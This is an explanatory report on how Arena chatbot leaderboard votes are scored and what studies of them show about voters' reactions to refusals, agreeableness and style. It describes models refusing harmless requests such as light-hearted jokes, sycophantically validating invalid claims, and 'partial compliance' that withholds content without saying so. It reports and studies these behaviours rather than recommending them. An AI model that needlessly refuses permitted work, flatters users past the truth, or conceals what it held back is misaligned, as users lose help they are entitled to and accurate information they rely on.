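# Refusals, agreeableness and style in chatbot leaderboard votes

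## How a public vote becomes a leaderboard score

Arena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types in a question or task, two chatbots answer it with their names hidden, and the visitor picks the better answer. From millions of these choices, the site computes a score for each chatbot, or "model", and publishes a ranking that the leading developers cite. Visitors choose what to ask and how to judge the answers, so researchers also use the votes to study what people want from an AI assistant, including how much they mind refusals, whether they favour answers that agree with them, and how far length and formatting sway them. The value of this evidence depends first on what a vote is and what the site does with it.

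The site grew out of a student research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The research collective LMSYS opened it to the public in spring 2023 (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023) and moved it to its own address, lmarena.ai, in 2024 (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site took the name LMArena from that address and shortened it to Arena in January 2026.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the method, reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users up to January 2024. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). The whole platform, which also ranks image, video and coding systems, had passed 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors by June 2026, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. Visitors pay nothing, and the company makes its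 money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other firms. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put that business at 100 million dollars in annualized revenue.

### What the visitor does

The site calls each comparison a battle. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site selects two models and shows their answers side by side. A visitor who cannot choose yet can keep talking to both models. The classic voting screen has four buttons: one for each answer, one for a tie and one for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the ranking.

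Chiang and colleagues asked voters which answer is better instead of asking for a grade because thousands of strangers will not apply one marking scheme consistently, but each of them can compare two texts. However, a vote for an answer doesn't show how good it is. The answer may have won because it was excellent or because the other one was worse, and apart from the "both are bad" button, the vote gives no way to tell these cases apart.

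Before counting votes, the site discards conversations that mention a model's or company's name, since a voter who knows the name may vote for the brand. Since September 2025, it has also removed the votes of users whose voting pattern looks statistically anomalous, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

The definition of a battle has changed over the years, and the changes affect scores. Since a redesign in May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting. The site draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as the conversation so far. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model gets the answer from its own side of the screen. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes are the first in their session and that one session had 118 votes. Counting the later votes lowered the scores of all of Google's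 Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The Gemini models' scores fell less when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model, so later votes partly measure how well a model continues from another model's text.

On 12 May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a second source. It had been converting a tenth of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. These battles include the earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding. Visitors can skip the vote, but Arena discards the skips, so every vote counted from this source has a winner. The changelog also reports that voters favoured the model on the left, and that models did better when the earlier turns came from a model by the same developer. Arena estimates both biases and removes them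 from the scores.

### From votes to points

Raw win rates would rank models poorly because models do not all face the same opponents. Arena pairs models of similar strength because a vote is most informative when the outcome is least certain. A strong model therefore faces mostly strong opponents. To account for this, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns wins and losses between pairs into one strength number per competitor.

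It can be written as a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each battle is one row of data. There is one column per chatbot, with +1 for the chatbot on the left, −1 for the one on the right and 0 for everyone else. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand chatbot wins and 0 if it loses. The regression then finds one coefficient b for each chatbot such that

P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b_left − b_right))

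fits the votes as closely as possible. Only the difference between two coefficients enters the formula. Two equal chatbots get a probability of one half, and a difference of one unit gives the stronger a 73% chance. Chiang and colleagues also weight each battle by the inverse of the probability with which the site chose that pairing, so that the pairings it favours do not dominate the fit.

Coefficients of this kind are small numbers, and Arena rescales them to look like chess ratings. In the chess formula, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, write out, the expected result depends on 10 raised to the rating difference divided by 400. Matching the two formulas gives the conversion:

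score difference = coefficient difference × 400 / ln 10

Since ln 10 is about 2.303, one unit of coefficient is worth about 174 points. A 50-point lead is then a coefficient difference of 0.288 and an expected win rate of 57%. A 100-point lead is 0.576, or 64%. It takes 200 points to reach 76%. (In a note on extensions of the method, Arena describes the rescaling as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000. Applied to the formula above, that would make a 100-point lead worth only 56%; the 400 belongs with powers of ten.)

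On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. A seven-point lead means an expected win rate of 51%. The leader would be expected to beat the fifteenth model, which had 1,493 points, about 55 times in 100, a difference no single visitor would notice. Granite 4.1 8B, a small open model with 1,305 points, should still win about 22 battles in 100 against the leader. Where Arena adds style features, such as length and formatting, to the same regression, these percentages hold for answers of similar style.

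Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every coefficient changes no prediction. LMArena's data post sets one old model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1,114 and scores all others relative to it.

The leaderboard launched with Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjusts two ratings after each game, so the results depend on the order of the games. Chiang and colleagues switched to the regression, which uses all battles at once, because it gives better statistical estimates. They give each coefficient a confidence interval that stays valid in large samples even where the Bradley–Terry formula is not exactly right. Beside each score, Arena now shows a rank and a "rank spread", which runs from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow.

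The formula can be wrong, since it gives each chatbot a single number and assumes that differences in strength add up along a chain of opponents. The early win rates that Chiang and colleagues published allow a rough check. GPT-4 Turbo beat an older GPT-4 68% of the time, and the older GPT-4 beat Mistral 7B 80% of the time. From these two rates, the formula predicts that GPT-4 Turbo beats Mistral 7B 89% of the time, and the observed rate was 90%. The chain from GPT-4 Turbo through Mistral Medium to Llama 2 7B fits less well, with 77% predicted and 86% observed, although one of its win rates comes from only 40 battles. One number per model seems a fair summary of an average contest, but it cannot show that a model is better at poems and worse at proofs, so Arena fits separate rankings by type of prompt.

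The score also doesn't predict single votes well. Tang and colleagues used Bradley–Terry ratings to forecast battles one after another in three public datasets. Excluding draws, the higher-rated model won only 61% to 70% of the time. The outcome also depends on the prompt, the particular answers and the person voting. Studies need thousands of battles to detect the effects of refusing or flattering amid that variation.

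### What a tie means

Draws make up roughly 30% to 40% of the battles in the same three datasets, and the regression described above does not account for them. Arena counts each draw as half a win and half a loss for each model, which pulls their scores together. The "expected win rate" is therefore an expected share of the points. If 35% of battles are draws, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 46% outright, draws 35% and loses about 19%. Counting a "both are bad" vote this way discards more information than counting an ordinary tie, because the formula uses only the difference between the two scores, which doesn't show that both answers failed.

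Counting a draw as half a win makes sense if draws mean that two models are equally good. Tang and colleagues doubted that they do. In the first of two tests, they re-ran four rating systems, including the Bradley–Terry model, and skipped the update whenever a battle ended in a draw. If draws were evidence of equal strength, discarding them should have made the ratings worse at predicting later battles. The predictions instead improved slightly, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms depending on the system (1.1% for Bradley–Terry), even though draws were still among the outcomes to be predicted. Discarding an equal number of battles at random made no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

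For the second test, GPT-4.1, a language model, scored 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0, which have one right answer that both models tend to give. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how often they drew. Draws were slightly rarer only in the tenth of pairings with the largest gaps, with risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96.

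The evidence is weaker than the headline ratios suggest. The difficulty ratings come from one language model, the middle of both scales shows no clear pattern, and a gain of about 1% in prediction would not reorder a leaderboard. But the direction of the effect still matters to anyone who reads the scores as measures of preference. If easy factual questions produce draws whichever models answer them, and each draw pulls two scores together, then the size of a lead depends partly on what visitors ask, and the same two models would score further apart on a site where visitors asked harder questions.

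### The public vote data

Arena publishes some of its votes, and outside researchers work mainly from two releases. LMSYS released the older one, which holds 57,477 battles, in 2024 for a contest to predict the votes on the data-science site Kaggle. Each row gives the two models' names, the prompts, both sets of answers and the outcome (left, right or tie). The dataset has no separate code for "both are bad".

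The newer set, which LMArena released with its data post, holds about 140,000 text battles from 17 April to 25 July 2025. A row again contains the two models and their full conversations, but the outcome now has four values, with "both bad" kept apart from "tie". Other fields record:

- the session to which a vote belongs and its place in that session, along with the earlier conversation that the two models inherited
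- counts of length and formatting marks in the answers, which anyone needs who wants to correct for style
- tags for the kind of prompt: mathematics, creative writing, coding, instruction following, and "hard" prompts

Slightly more than half of the recent prompts are in English. About 37% count as hard and 26% as coding, against 12% for creative writing, so the typical battle is closer to a work task than to small talk. The session field matters because votes in one session usually come from one person on one topic, and an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of its results. LMArena kept only the first vote of each session when it described its prompts.

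Neither release has a field for the voter's reason. A visitor who asks about a drug dose and prefers the left-hand answer may know the correct dose or may have liked the reassuring tone, but the vote enters the regression as a 1 either way. Researchers therefore infer reasons by comparing many battles in which only one answer has some feature, such as a refusal or a bulleted list.

The data also do not show whether the voter checked anything. The site does not require it, and most people will not run the code or look up the citation before they vote. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is evidence that voters do not choose at random. But that agreement is an average, so it cannot show which votes went to a fluent but wrong answer.

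For refusals, the most important gap is that votes leave out the views of people outside the conversation, because only the person who asked can vote. If someone wants help with a threatening letter to a former partner, and one model writes it while the other declines, only the sender votes. An automatic filter flagged only about 3% of requests as unsafe in the data to January 2024. Votes also leave out how the answer later worked out for the voter, because people vote after reading it but before acting on it.

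## Measuring what a refusal costs

Researchers can use battles in which one model declines a request and the other fulfills it to estimate how much refusing lowers a model's chance of winning the vote. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, did this with the older public release of 57,477 battles, keeping the 49,938 in which the visitor sent a single prompt and then voted. In a longer conversation, the visitor can rephrase the request or try to persuade the model to comply, so the vote can't be attributed to a single refusal.

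### Sorting the answers

Pasch sorted answers by the model's reason for holding back and by whether it still attempted the task. In an ethical refusal, the model declines on grounds of safety, law or propriety. For example, a model apologises and stops when asked how to hack a computer. In a technical refusal, the model declines because it lacks the ability or information, as when it replies to a question about the current gold price that it has no live data. In a disclaimer, the model states a reservation of either kind but still attempts the task. One model, for example, wrote that it did not encourage gambling and then supplied the betting formula. Pasch classed all other answers as normal.

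Some answers fit two categories, so the study used rules to classify them. A refusal that gives both an ethical and a technical reason counts as ethical. An answer that declines the task but offers something else, such as information on legal alternatives to a drug, still counts as a refusal, so the refusal group includes some fairly helpful answers.

Refusals are rare, so a random sample would contain few of them. Pasch instead searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", found about 6,700 battles with at least one such phrase, and labelled both answers in 1,750 of them by hand. Of these 3,500 answers, 17% were ethical refusals and 18% technical ones. Only one person did the labelling. As a check, GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same answers, and the two sets of labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A second look at 50 of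 the disagreements favoured the human label in 49, but this was the study's own review, not an independent one.

Pasch then used the labelled answers to train a classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt for sorting text. He held back a fifth of the labelled data for testing. The classifier picked the right category out of five for 88% of those answers, compared with 80% for the best of the older methods he tried.

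That accuracy may not hold for the full dataset, because the test answers also came from the phrase search. About 41% of the hand-labelled answers were normal, compared with 87% of all answers. If the classifier mistook even 1% of the 87,000 normal answers for ethical refusals, these mistakes would make up about a third of the 2,655 answers in that category. Normal answers in the refusal group would raise its win rate, making the penalty for refusing look smaller than it is.

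### Win rates and the opponent's answer

| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

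Normal answers won 36% of their battles, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. These raw rates depend on how the other model responded. A prompt that leads one model to refuse will often lead the other to refuse too, and a visitor who sees two refusals will probably vote "tie" or "both are bad", which this dataset doesn't distinguish. That would explain why 41% of ethical refusals ended in a tie.

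Pasch therefore also split the battles by the opponent's type of answer. Against a normal answer, an ethical refusal won only 4% of the time. By comparison, a normal answer wins on average roughly 35% of the time against another normal answer, since about 31% of those battles are ties and the two sides split the rest evenly.

Splitting the results by opponent matters most for answers with an ethical disclaimer. These won 38% of all their battles, slightly more than normal answers did, but only 27% of their battles against normal answers. Many of their wins probably came against models that refused the same prompt. Voters seem to dislike ethical disclaimers, though far less than they dislike refusals.

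### The penalty in Arena points

Refusals might also win less often because they are short, or because the models that refuse most are weaker in general. To separate these influences, Pasch ran three linear regressions, one each for winning, losing and tying. They compare each type of answer with a normal answer, controlling for the two models, the opponent's type of answer, the length of both answers and the similarity of both to the prompt. The refusal penalty, meaning the drop in the chance of winning, was 37 percentage points for ethical refusals and 21 for technical ones.

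One entry in the main results table is wrong. Every battle ends in a win, a loss or a tie, so the changes in the three probabilities must add up to zero. The changes for technical refusals do (−0.214 + 0.162 + 0.052 = 0), but those for ethical refusals, −0.375, +0.320 and +0.005, add up to −0.050. The +0.005 is almost certainly a misprint for +0.055, the value in the paper's appendix, which brings the sum to zero.

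Arena counts a tie as half a win, so the cost of an ethical refusal in expected share of the points is

−0.375 + 0.055 / 2 ≈ −0.35,

or about 35 percentage points. The same sum gives 19 for a technical refusal and 9 to 10 for a disclaimer of either kind.

A model that would otherwise break even with its opponents but refuses 3% of prompts on ethical grounds loses 0.03 × 35, or about 1 percentage point, so its expected share falls from 50% to 49%. That is about 7 points on the Arena scale, and the leader's margin over second place in November 2026 was also 7 points. If the model refuses 10% of prompts, its share falls to 46.5% and it loses about 24 points.

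The example assumes that the opponents answer the prompts that this model refuses. Scores are relative, so the model loses less when its opponents refuse too. In the table's raw figures, which include such cases, normal answers took 51.5% of the points and ethical refusals took 28.5%, a gap of 23 percentage points. With that gap, the losses would be about 5 and 16 Arena points.

The regression compares answers of equal length, so it leaves out what a refusal loses by being short. A refusal half a standard deviation shorter than the average answer would lose about 3 percentage points more.

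### Cause and effect, and newer models

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch made no causal adjustment. Refusals cluster on risky prompts, and people who send such prompts may behave differently whatever response they get. This objection is weaker for battles than for ordinary chats, because in a battle the same visitor judges two responses to the same prompt. But a battle doesn't reveal how the refusing model would have done if it had answered, and it might have answered badly and lost anyway.

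Kireyev made that comparison using chats with a single model. Chatbots' replies are partly random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in another. In one log, ten conversations opened with the same request for an episode of a children's series in which a girl hypnotises her cousin. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. If chance determines which conversations get a refusal, a difference in what users do next is an effect of the refusal.

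He applied this to two public collections of chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept only prompts that an automatic moderation filter had scored as at least slightly risky. A language model labelled whether each first answer was a refusal. He then compared conversations with similar prompts and risk scores, and measured whether the user sent another message.

Thirteen combinations of model and data source had enough conversations for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adjusting for differences between prompts changed the estimate a lot for some models. Before the adjustment, users of Koala-13B, an early open model, continued 21 percentage points less often after refusals. After it, the gap was about 3 points, which could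 be due to chance.

These results include some models newer than those in Pasch's data, which LMSYS released in 2024. Kireyev found that the loss from a refusal shrank across three versions of GPT-4, from 17 points for the March 2023 version to 13 for November 2023 and 10 for January 2024. For GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025, he estimated a loss of 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 0.3.

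Sending another message after a refusal is not a sign of approval, so it doesn't show that people now accept refusals. Kireyev estimated that refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo made another message 8 points *more* likely, though the interval included zero. Of the follow-up messages that contained text, 78% retried or escalated the refused request. People who sent such messages would presumably vote against the refusal in a battle.

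The effect of a refusal also varies with the users. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in a sample of ordinary traffic and 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky prompts, so a single figure would be misleading even for one model.

Votes from 2025 offer only indirect evidence of a refusal penalty. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) modeled voters' tastes using Arena data from 2024 and 2025 and found that voters strongly dislike tentative answers. That fits with a continuing refusal penalty, but a tentative answer may still complete the whole task.

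The wording of refusals also differs between recent models, even within one family. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models phrase refusals, found an apology or regret in 14% of refusals by Qwen3-8B and 61% of those by the larger Qwen3-32B. Of the larger model's refusals, 18% are bare, compared with 9% when it reasons before answering. If wording affects votes, a penalty averaged over models from 2024 and earlier may not be accurate for either Qwen3 model.

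Researchers could repeat the measurement on the newer public votes using Pasch's classifier, which is also public. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) counts 53 models in that release. Researchers could also refit the scores without the battles in which either model refused. The change in each model's score would measure its loss from refusing in Arena points, although a model that refuses the prompts it is worst at would gain an undeserved advantage in the refitted ranking.

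### How a model words its refusal

Pasch also compared ethical refusals with one another. Refusals one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often, and those one standard deviation closer to the prompt in meaning won 1.6 points more often. He measured closeness with a program that turns texts into numbers and compares them, so a stock apology scores low and a refusal that discusses the request scores high. Technical refusals one standard deviation closer to the prompt won 2.5 points more often, while length made no clear difference.

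Longer refusals gain about as much as longer answers of any kind, since one standard deviation of length adds 8 points across all answers. Most refusals are brief, and few will differ in length by a full standard deviation, so the gain will usually be smaller than that. Kireyev used a very different method and also found that longer refusals did better. When he split GPT-4 Turbo's refusals at their median length, the shorter half reduced further messages by 16.6 points and the longer half by 9.6.

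Neither study shows what it is about a longer refusal that helps. It may be the explanation, the offer of an alternative, or some useful information that comes with it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested these separately in an experiment with 480 people in the United States, recruited through the survey site Prolific. Each participant used four mock chatbots, one for each of four areas: offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy. For each chatbot they saw two requests, one with a harmless motive and one with a malicious motive that they were to imagine as their own. GPT-4o had written the answers in advance, in five versions:

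- a direct refusal without a reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection, which declines but offers related information
- partial compliance, which stays general and leaves out anything a person could act on, without ever stating that it is refusing
- full compliance

One request in each pair got full compliance, and the other got one of the four kinds of refusal. Participants rated every answer on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

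Full compliance did best, and direct refusal did worst on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again. Partial compliance was the best of the four refusals. On every positive measure, its drop from full compliance was less than half that of direct refusal. Explanations came next, slightly ahead of redirections. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises earlier user studies, which likewise found that people prefer explanations and alternatives to a plain denial.

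A drawback of partial compliance is that the user may not know the model has held something back. Zheng and colleagues themselves say it creates "an illusion of compliance". Pasch's disclaimers, by contrast, state the reservation openly. His classifier would probably count a partly compliant answer as normal, since it contains no refusal. If models often answered this way on Arena, the measured refusal penalty would not reflect part of their caution.

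Chatbots seem to use partial compliance rarely. Zheng and colleagues sent potentially harmful requests to nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found partial compliance less common than other kinds of refusal. They also tested six reward models, which score answers during training, and these often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals. Training on such scores would make a model less likely to give the refusals that participants liked best.

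### Refusal as such, or needless refusal

If voters dislike only refusals of requests they consider harmless, the penalty for refusing should shrink or disappear when a request is plainly harmful. Pasch tested this by running the prompts behind the 2,655 ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags categories such as violence, hate and illegal activity. The filter flagged 796 of the prompts. The other 1,859 (70%) included requests for light-hearted jokes and for help cheating in video games.

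Refusals of prompts that the filter flagged as harmful won 11% of their battles and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Voters were therefore somewhat more lenient when the prompt was flagged, as one would expect if needless refusals annoy them more. But even refusals of flagged prompts lost about four times as often as they won.

The difference may come from the other model's answers rather than from voters' leniency. Battles on flagged prompts ended in a tie more often (45% against 38%), which suggests that the other model also refused more often. A refusal does better against another refusal, whatever the voter thinks of the request. Pasch's comparison does not account for the other model's answer here. A better test would compare flagged with unflagged prompts only in battles where one model refused and the other answered normally.

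The results for single categories add little. Refusals of prompts flagged as hate speech won 17% of the time, but that is only about seven wins out of 41. The rows for sexual content (42 refusals) and violence (234) have identical percentages throughout, as do the two rows for illegal activity (443 and 199), which looks like a copying error.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that people dislike refusal itself, whatever their motive for asking. The motive that participants were asked to imagine had a negligible effect on their ratings, and they preferred full compliance even when the motive was malicious. Those given a malicious motive reacted more negatively to a refusal than those given a harmless one. However, the researchers could not check whether participants kept to the role, and someone who really wants to hurt a former partner may react differently from someone who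 is paid to imagine it.

How well an answer matched participants' expectations explained more of the variation in every rating than anything else the researchers measured. Participants reported that match in the same questionnaire as their other ratings, so a general liking for an answer could have raised both. But if expectations do matter, the refusal penalty should depend on what people expect from chatbots, and it may change as they get used to more or less restrictive ones.

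### What visitors choose to ask

The conversion into points treats the prompts as fixed, but people choose what to ask, and they may take risky requests to a model they expect to answer. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, included this behavior in a discrete choice model of Arena votes. Discrete choice models are a standard tool in economics for inferring how much people value each option from what they choose, and the Bradley–Terry model is a simple example. In Kireyev and Vitorino's model, a user decides whether to make a safe or a risky request, and which chatbot gives the best answer, given the chance that it will refuse.

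Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models give better answers and hold larger market shares than open-source models, but also refuse more often. Weaker open-source models can therefore attract users who make risky requests. Requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy would remove that advantage and could concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models.

This result depends on more assumptions than a win rate does. Visitors to Arena don't choose which models they see in a battle and pay nothing for the answers, so their votes are at best indirect evidence of which product they would use. But the study shows that refusal rates depend on the audience. The 3% and 10% in the example above would vary from site to site, because the same model will refuse more often where people send riskier prompts, and a strict model will lose more points there.

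### Only the person refused can vote

Only the person who was refused can vote, so a lost vote counts the same whether the model declined to write a threatening letter or a harmless joke. A model can therefore lose points for refusals that most people would approve of, and its score doesn't separate these from mistaken refusals. This is the strongest objection to treating the refusal penalty as a fault in the models.

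The usual reply is that the penalty mostly reflects fair complaints about overcautious models. Pasch found that 70% of ethical refusals concerned prompts that the filter did not flag, many of them trivial. These refusals also did worse in the votes than refusals of flagged prompts. If ties count as half a win and the average normal answer is the benchmark, refusals of unflagged prompts account for about three quarters of the points lost through ethical refusals.

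The reply is reasonable, but an unflagged prompt is not always harmless. The filter checks the wording of a request, which may not reveal its purpose. Zheng and colleagues built their experiment on such cases. For example, a request for classic jokes could come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone looking for jokes to use against a particular group. Pasch's figures also come from a period when models may have refused more trivial requests than they do now. If developers have since removed the needless refusals, a larger share of those that remain will be justified, and the reply will be weaker for current models. To find out, someone other than the visitor would have to judge whether each refused request deserved an answer.

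## Measuring whether voters reward agreement

Agreement is harder to study in votes than refusal, because agreeing with someone is often the right answer. A user who has found the real cause of a bug should be told they are right. If winning answers agree with users more often than losing ones, voters may be rewarding flattery or accuracy, and counting agreement doesn't show which. It measures agreeableness, which is how far an answer endorses what the user claims, prefers or has done, whether or not the endorsement is warranted. Sycophancy is a narrower term for agreement or flattery where correction or qualification was needed. A cheerful tone is neither, since an answer can disagree cheerfully.

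Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, 94% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. Most counted bending to a user's claims or opinions as sycophancy, and most counted open flattery, but they were divided over softening feedback and avoiding criticism. The choice of definition can reverse a model's ranking. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes its facts, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT, which looks mainly at replies to people seeking personal advice, ranks it as the least.

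### Judging the claim before the answer

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, get round the problem by judging the user's claim first. Their grader is a language model with written rules and worked examples. It picks out the claims in a user's message and gives each one a validity label:

- valid: accurate and well supported
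- partially valid: true as far as it goes, but missing an important qualification
- invalid: contradicted by the evidence, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from space
- unsupported: open to evidence but without any, such as the claim that turmeric cures arthritis
- contested: a matter on which experts disagree, such as whether remote work is more productive
- religious or value-based
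- unverifiable: about the user's own experience, such as "My boss yelled at me today"

The grader then classifies how the answer treats the claim, on a scale from strong challenge (0) through soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission and implicit validation to explicit validation (6). This score measures agreeableness, regardless of whether the claim is true. Two yes-or-no flags combine the answer's type with the claim's validity label. An answer shows inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenges a valid one.

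In one of the study's examples, a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. One answer mentions "various theories" and calls the picture complex and still debated. This counts as implicit agreement with an invalid claim because it treats a settled question as open. A search for phrases such as "you're right" would miss it.

To test the grader, three of the authors labelled 299 answers for inappropriate agreement, discussing the cases where they differed before finalising their labels. The grader matched the majority label on 275 answers (92%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. In all 24 errors, it flagged agreement that the majority found acceptable. On a second set of 99 examples, it matched the experts' agreed label on 92.

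Both results concern the yes-or-no flag. The study's main finding uses the 0-to-6 score, on which graders agree much less. Two other language models regraded the Arena battles and a second set of comparisons. Any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, for only 54% to 61% of the answer pairs. A grader's verdict on a single battle is therefore unreliable, and only averages over many battles are informative.

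### The size of the preference

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 comparisons from each of three datasets and graded those in which the user made at least one claim. The first dataset was Arena. In the second, HH-RLHF from the AI developer Anthropic, paid crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In the third, Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers, and the researchers converted each choice into pairwise comparisons.

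| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (points) | Wins for the more agreeable answer, where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. For Arena that is 28.4 − 19.8 = 8.6 points, or about 3,620 battles against 2,530. If the battles are independent, sampling error is roughly 1.2 points either way, too small to explain the margin. The margins from the other two graders, which covered fewer battles, were 9.2 and 10.2 points.

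The margin depends on how often the two answers tie in agreeableness, so the last column of the table gives the win rate with ties excluded. In the 48% of Arena battles where the answers differed, the more agreeable one won 28.4 / (28.4 + 19.8), or 59% of the time, the same rate as in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF has a larger margin because its answers differed in agreeableness more often. Its crowdworkers favored agreement no more than Arena's visitors did.

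The effect is much smaller than the refusal penalty. These percentages cover only battles with a winner. If about 31% of battles end in a tie vote, as in the older Arena data, and each tie counts as half a win, the more agreeable answer's share falls from 59% to 56%. That is 6 points above an even split, whereas an ethical refusal lowers a model's share by about 35 points. Many prompts also contain no claim to agree with. If the Arena sample reached the full 50,000 battles, only a quarter of them contained one. A model that gave the more agreeable answer every time the two differed in agreeableness would then gain about 0.8 percentage points overall, or 5 Arena points.

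Even this may overstate the effect of agreement, because the margin compares raw proportions without controlling for anything else. The stronger model in a battle may win for reasons unrelated to agreement, and agreeable answers may also be longer. Refusals are a more serious problem, since the grader may well score them as challenges to the user. Pasch found that an ethical refusal almost never beats a normal answer, so if just 3% of the graded battles compared the two, they could account for between 2 and 3 of the 8.6 points. Grading errors would have the opposite effect if they are unrelated to the votes, pulling the measured margin towards zero.

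Community Alignment shows that a preference for agreement is not universal in human feedback, but the reason is unclear. Language doesn't explain the difference from Arena, since the margin in the English part alone is +0.7. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators judge with values more explicitly in mind. The prompts also differ, with claims about the user's own character or abilities appearing in 37% of the Community Alignment examples and 10% of the Arena ones. A check by another group would be useful, because several of the study's authors helped build Community Alignment and they recommend collecting data from representative groups, as it does.

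### Deserved and undeserved agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validating answers is weak and "concentrated where agreement is often appropriate". The first half of this fits the Arena votes. The second half fits them less well, as the margins for different kinds of claim show:

| User's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
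| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +7.9 | +8.6 | −1.5 |

The reading holds for factual claims, since Arena voters favoured agreement more when the claim was valid than when it was contested. This need not reflect a taste for agreement, because an answer that disputes a true statement is wrong. The pattern reverses for moral and interpersonal matters. The largest margin in the table, +23.4, is for battles in which the user's claim was invalid, and the next largest is for contested moral claims, where a good answer would present more than one side.

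The +23.4 is uncertain because the study gives neither an error margin nor the number of Arena battles behind it, only a minimum of 100 battles per figure. The sampling error would be about 14 points either way with 100 battles and about 4 with 1,000. Even with 100 battles, the result would be above zero, but it might not differ from the +14.2 for valid factual claims. It is also the largest of many such figures, and the largest tends to be an overestimate.

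The label "invalid, moral" is also less precise than it sounds. The graded Arena prompts contain 2.5 claims on average, and the study seems to classify each battle by its least valid claim and by every topic that any of its claims touches. A prompt that combines a false factual statement with a moral opinion could therefore put a battle in this group. Prompts in this group are probably also among those that models refuse most. In one of the study's test cases, a tenant wants to use several fake accounts to destroy a landlord's ratings. If one model helps and the other declines, a vote for the first adds to the agreeableness margin, but that vote may only reflect the refusal penalty.

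How the user presents a claim seems to matter about as much as whether it is true. The grader rates each user's openness to criticism from the wording and tone of the message. For valid claims, the Arena margin is +21.8 when the user seems to want validation and +13.4 when the user invites criticism. For invalid claims from users who invite criticism, the margin is −3.5, a slight preference for the answer that corrects them.

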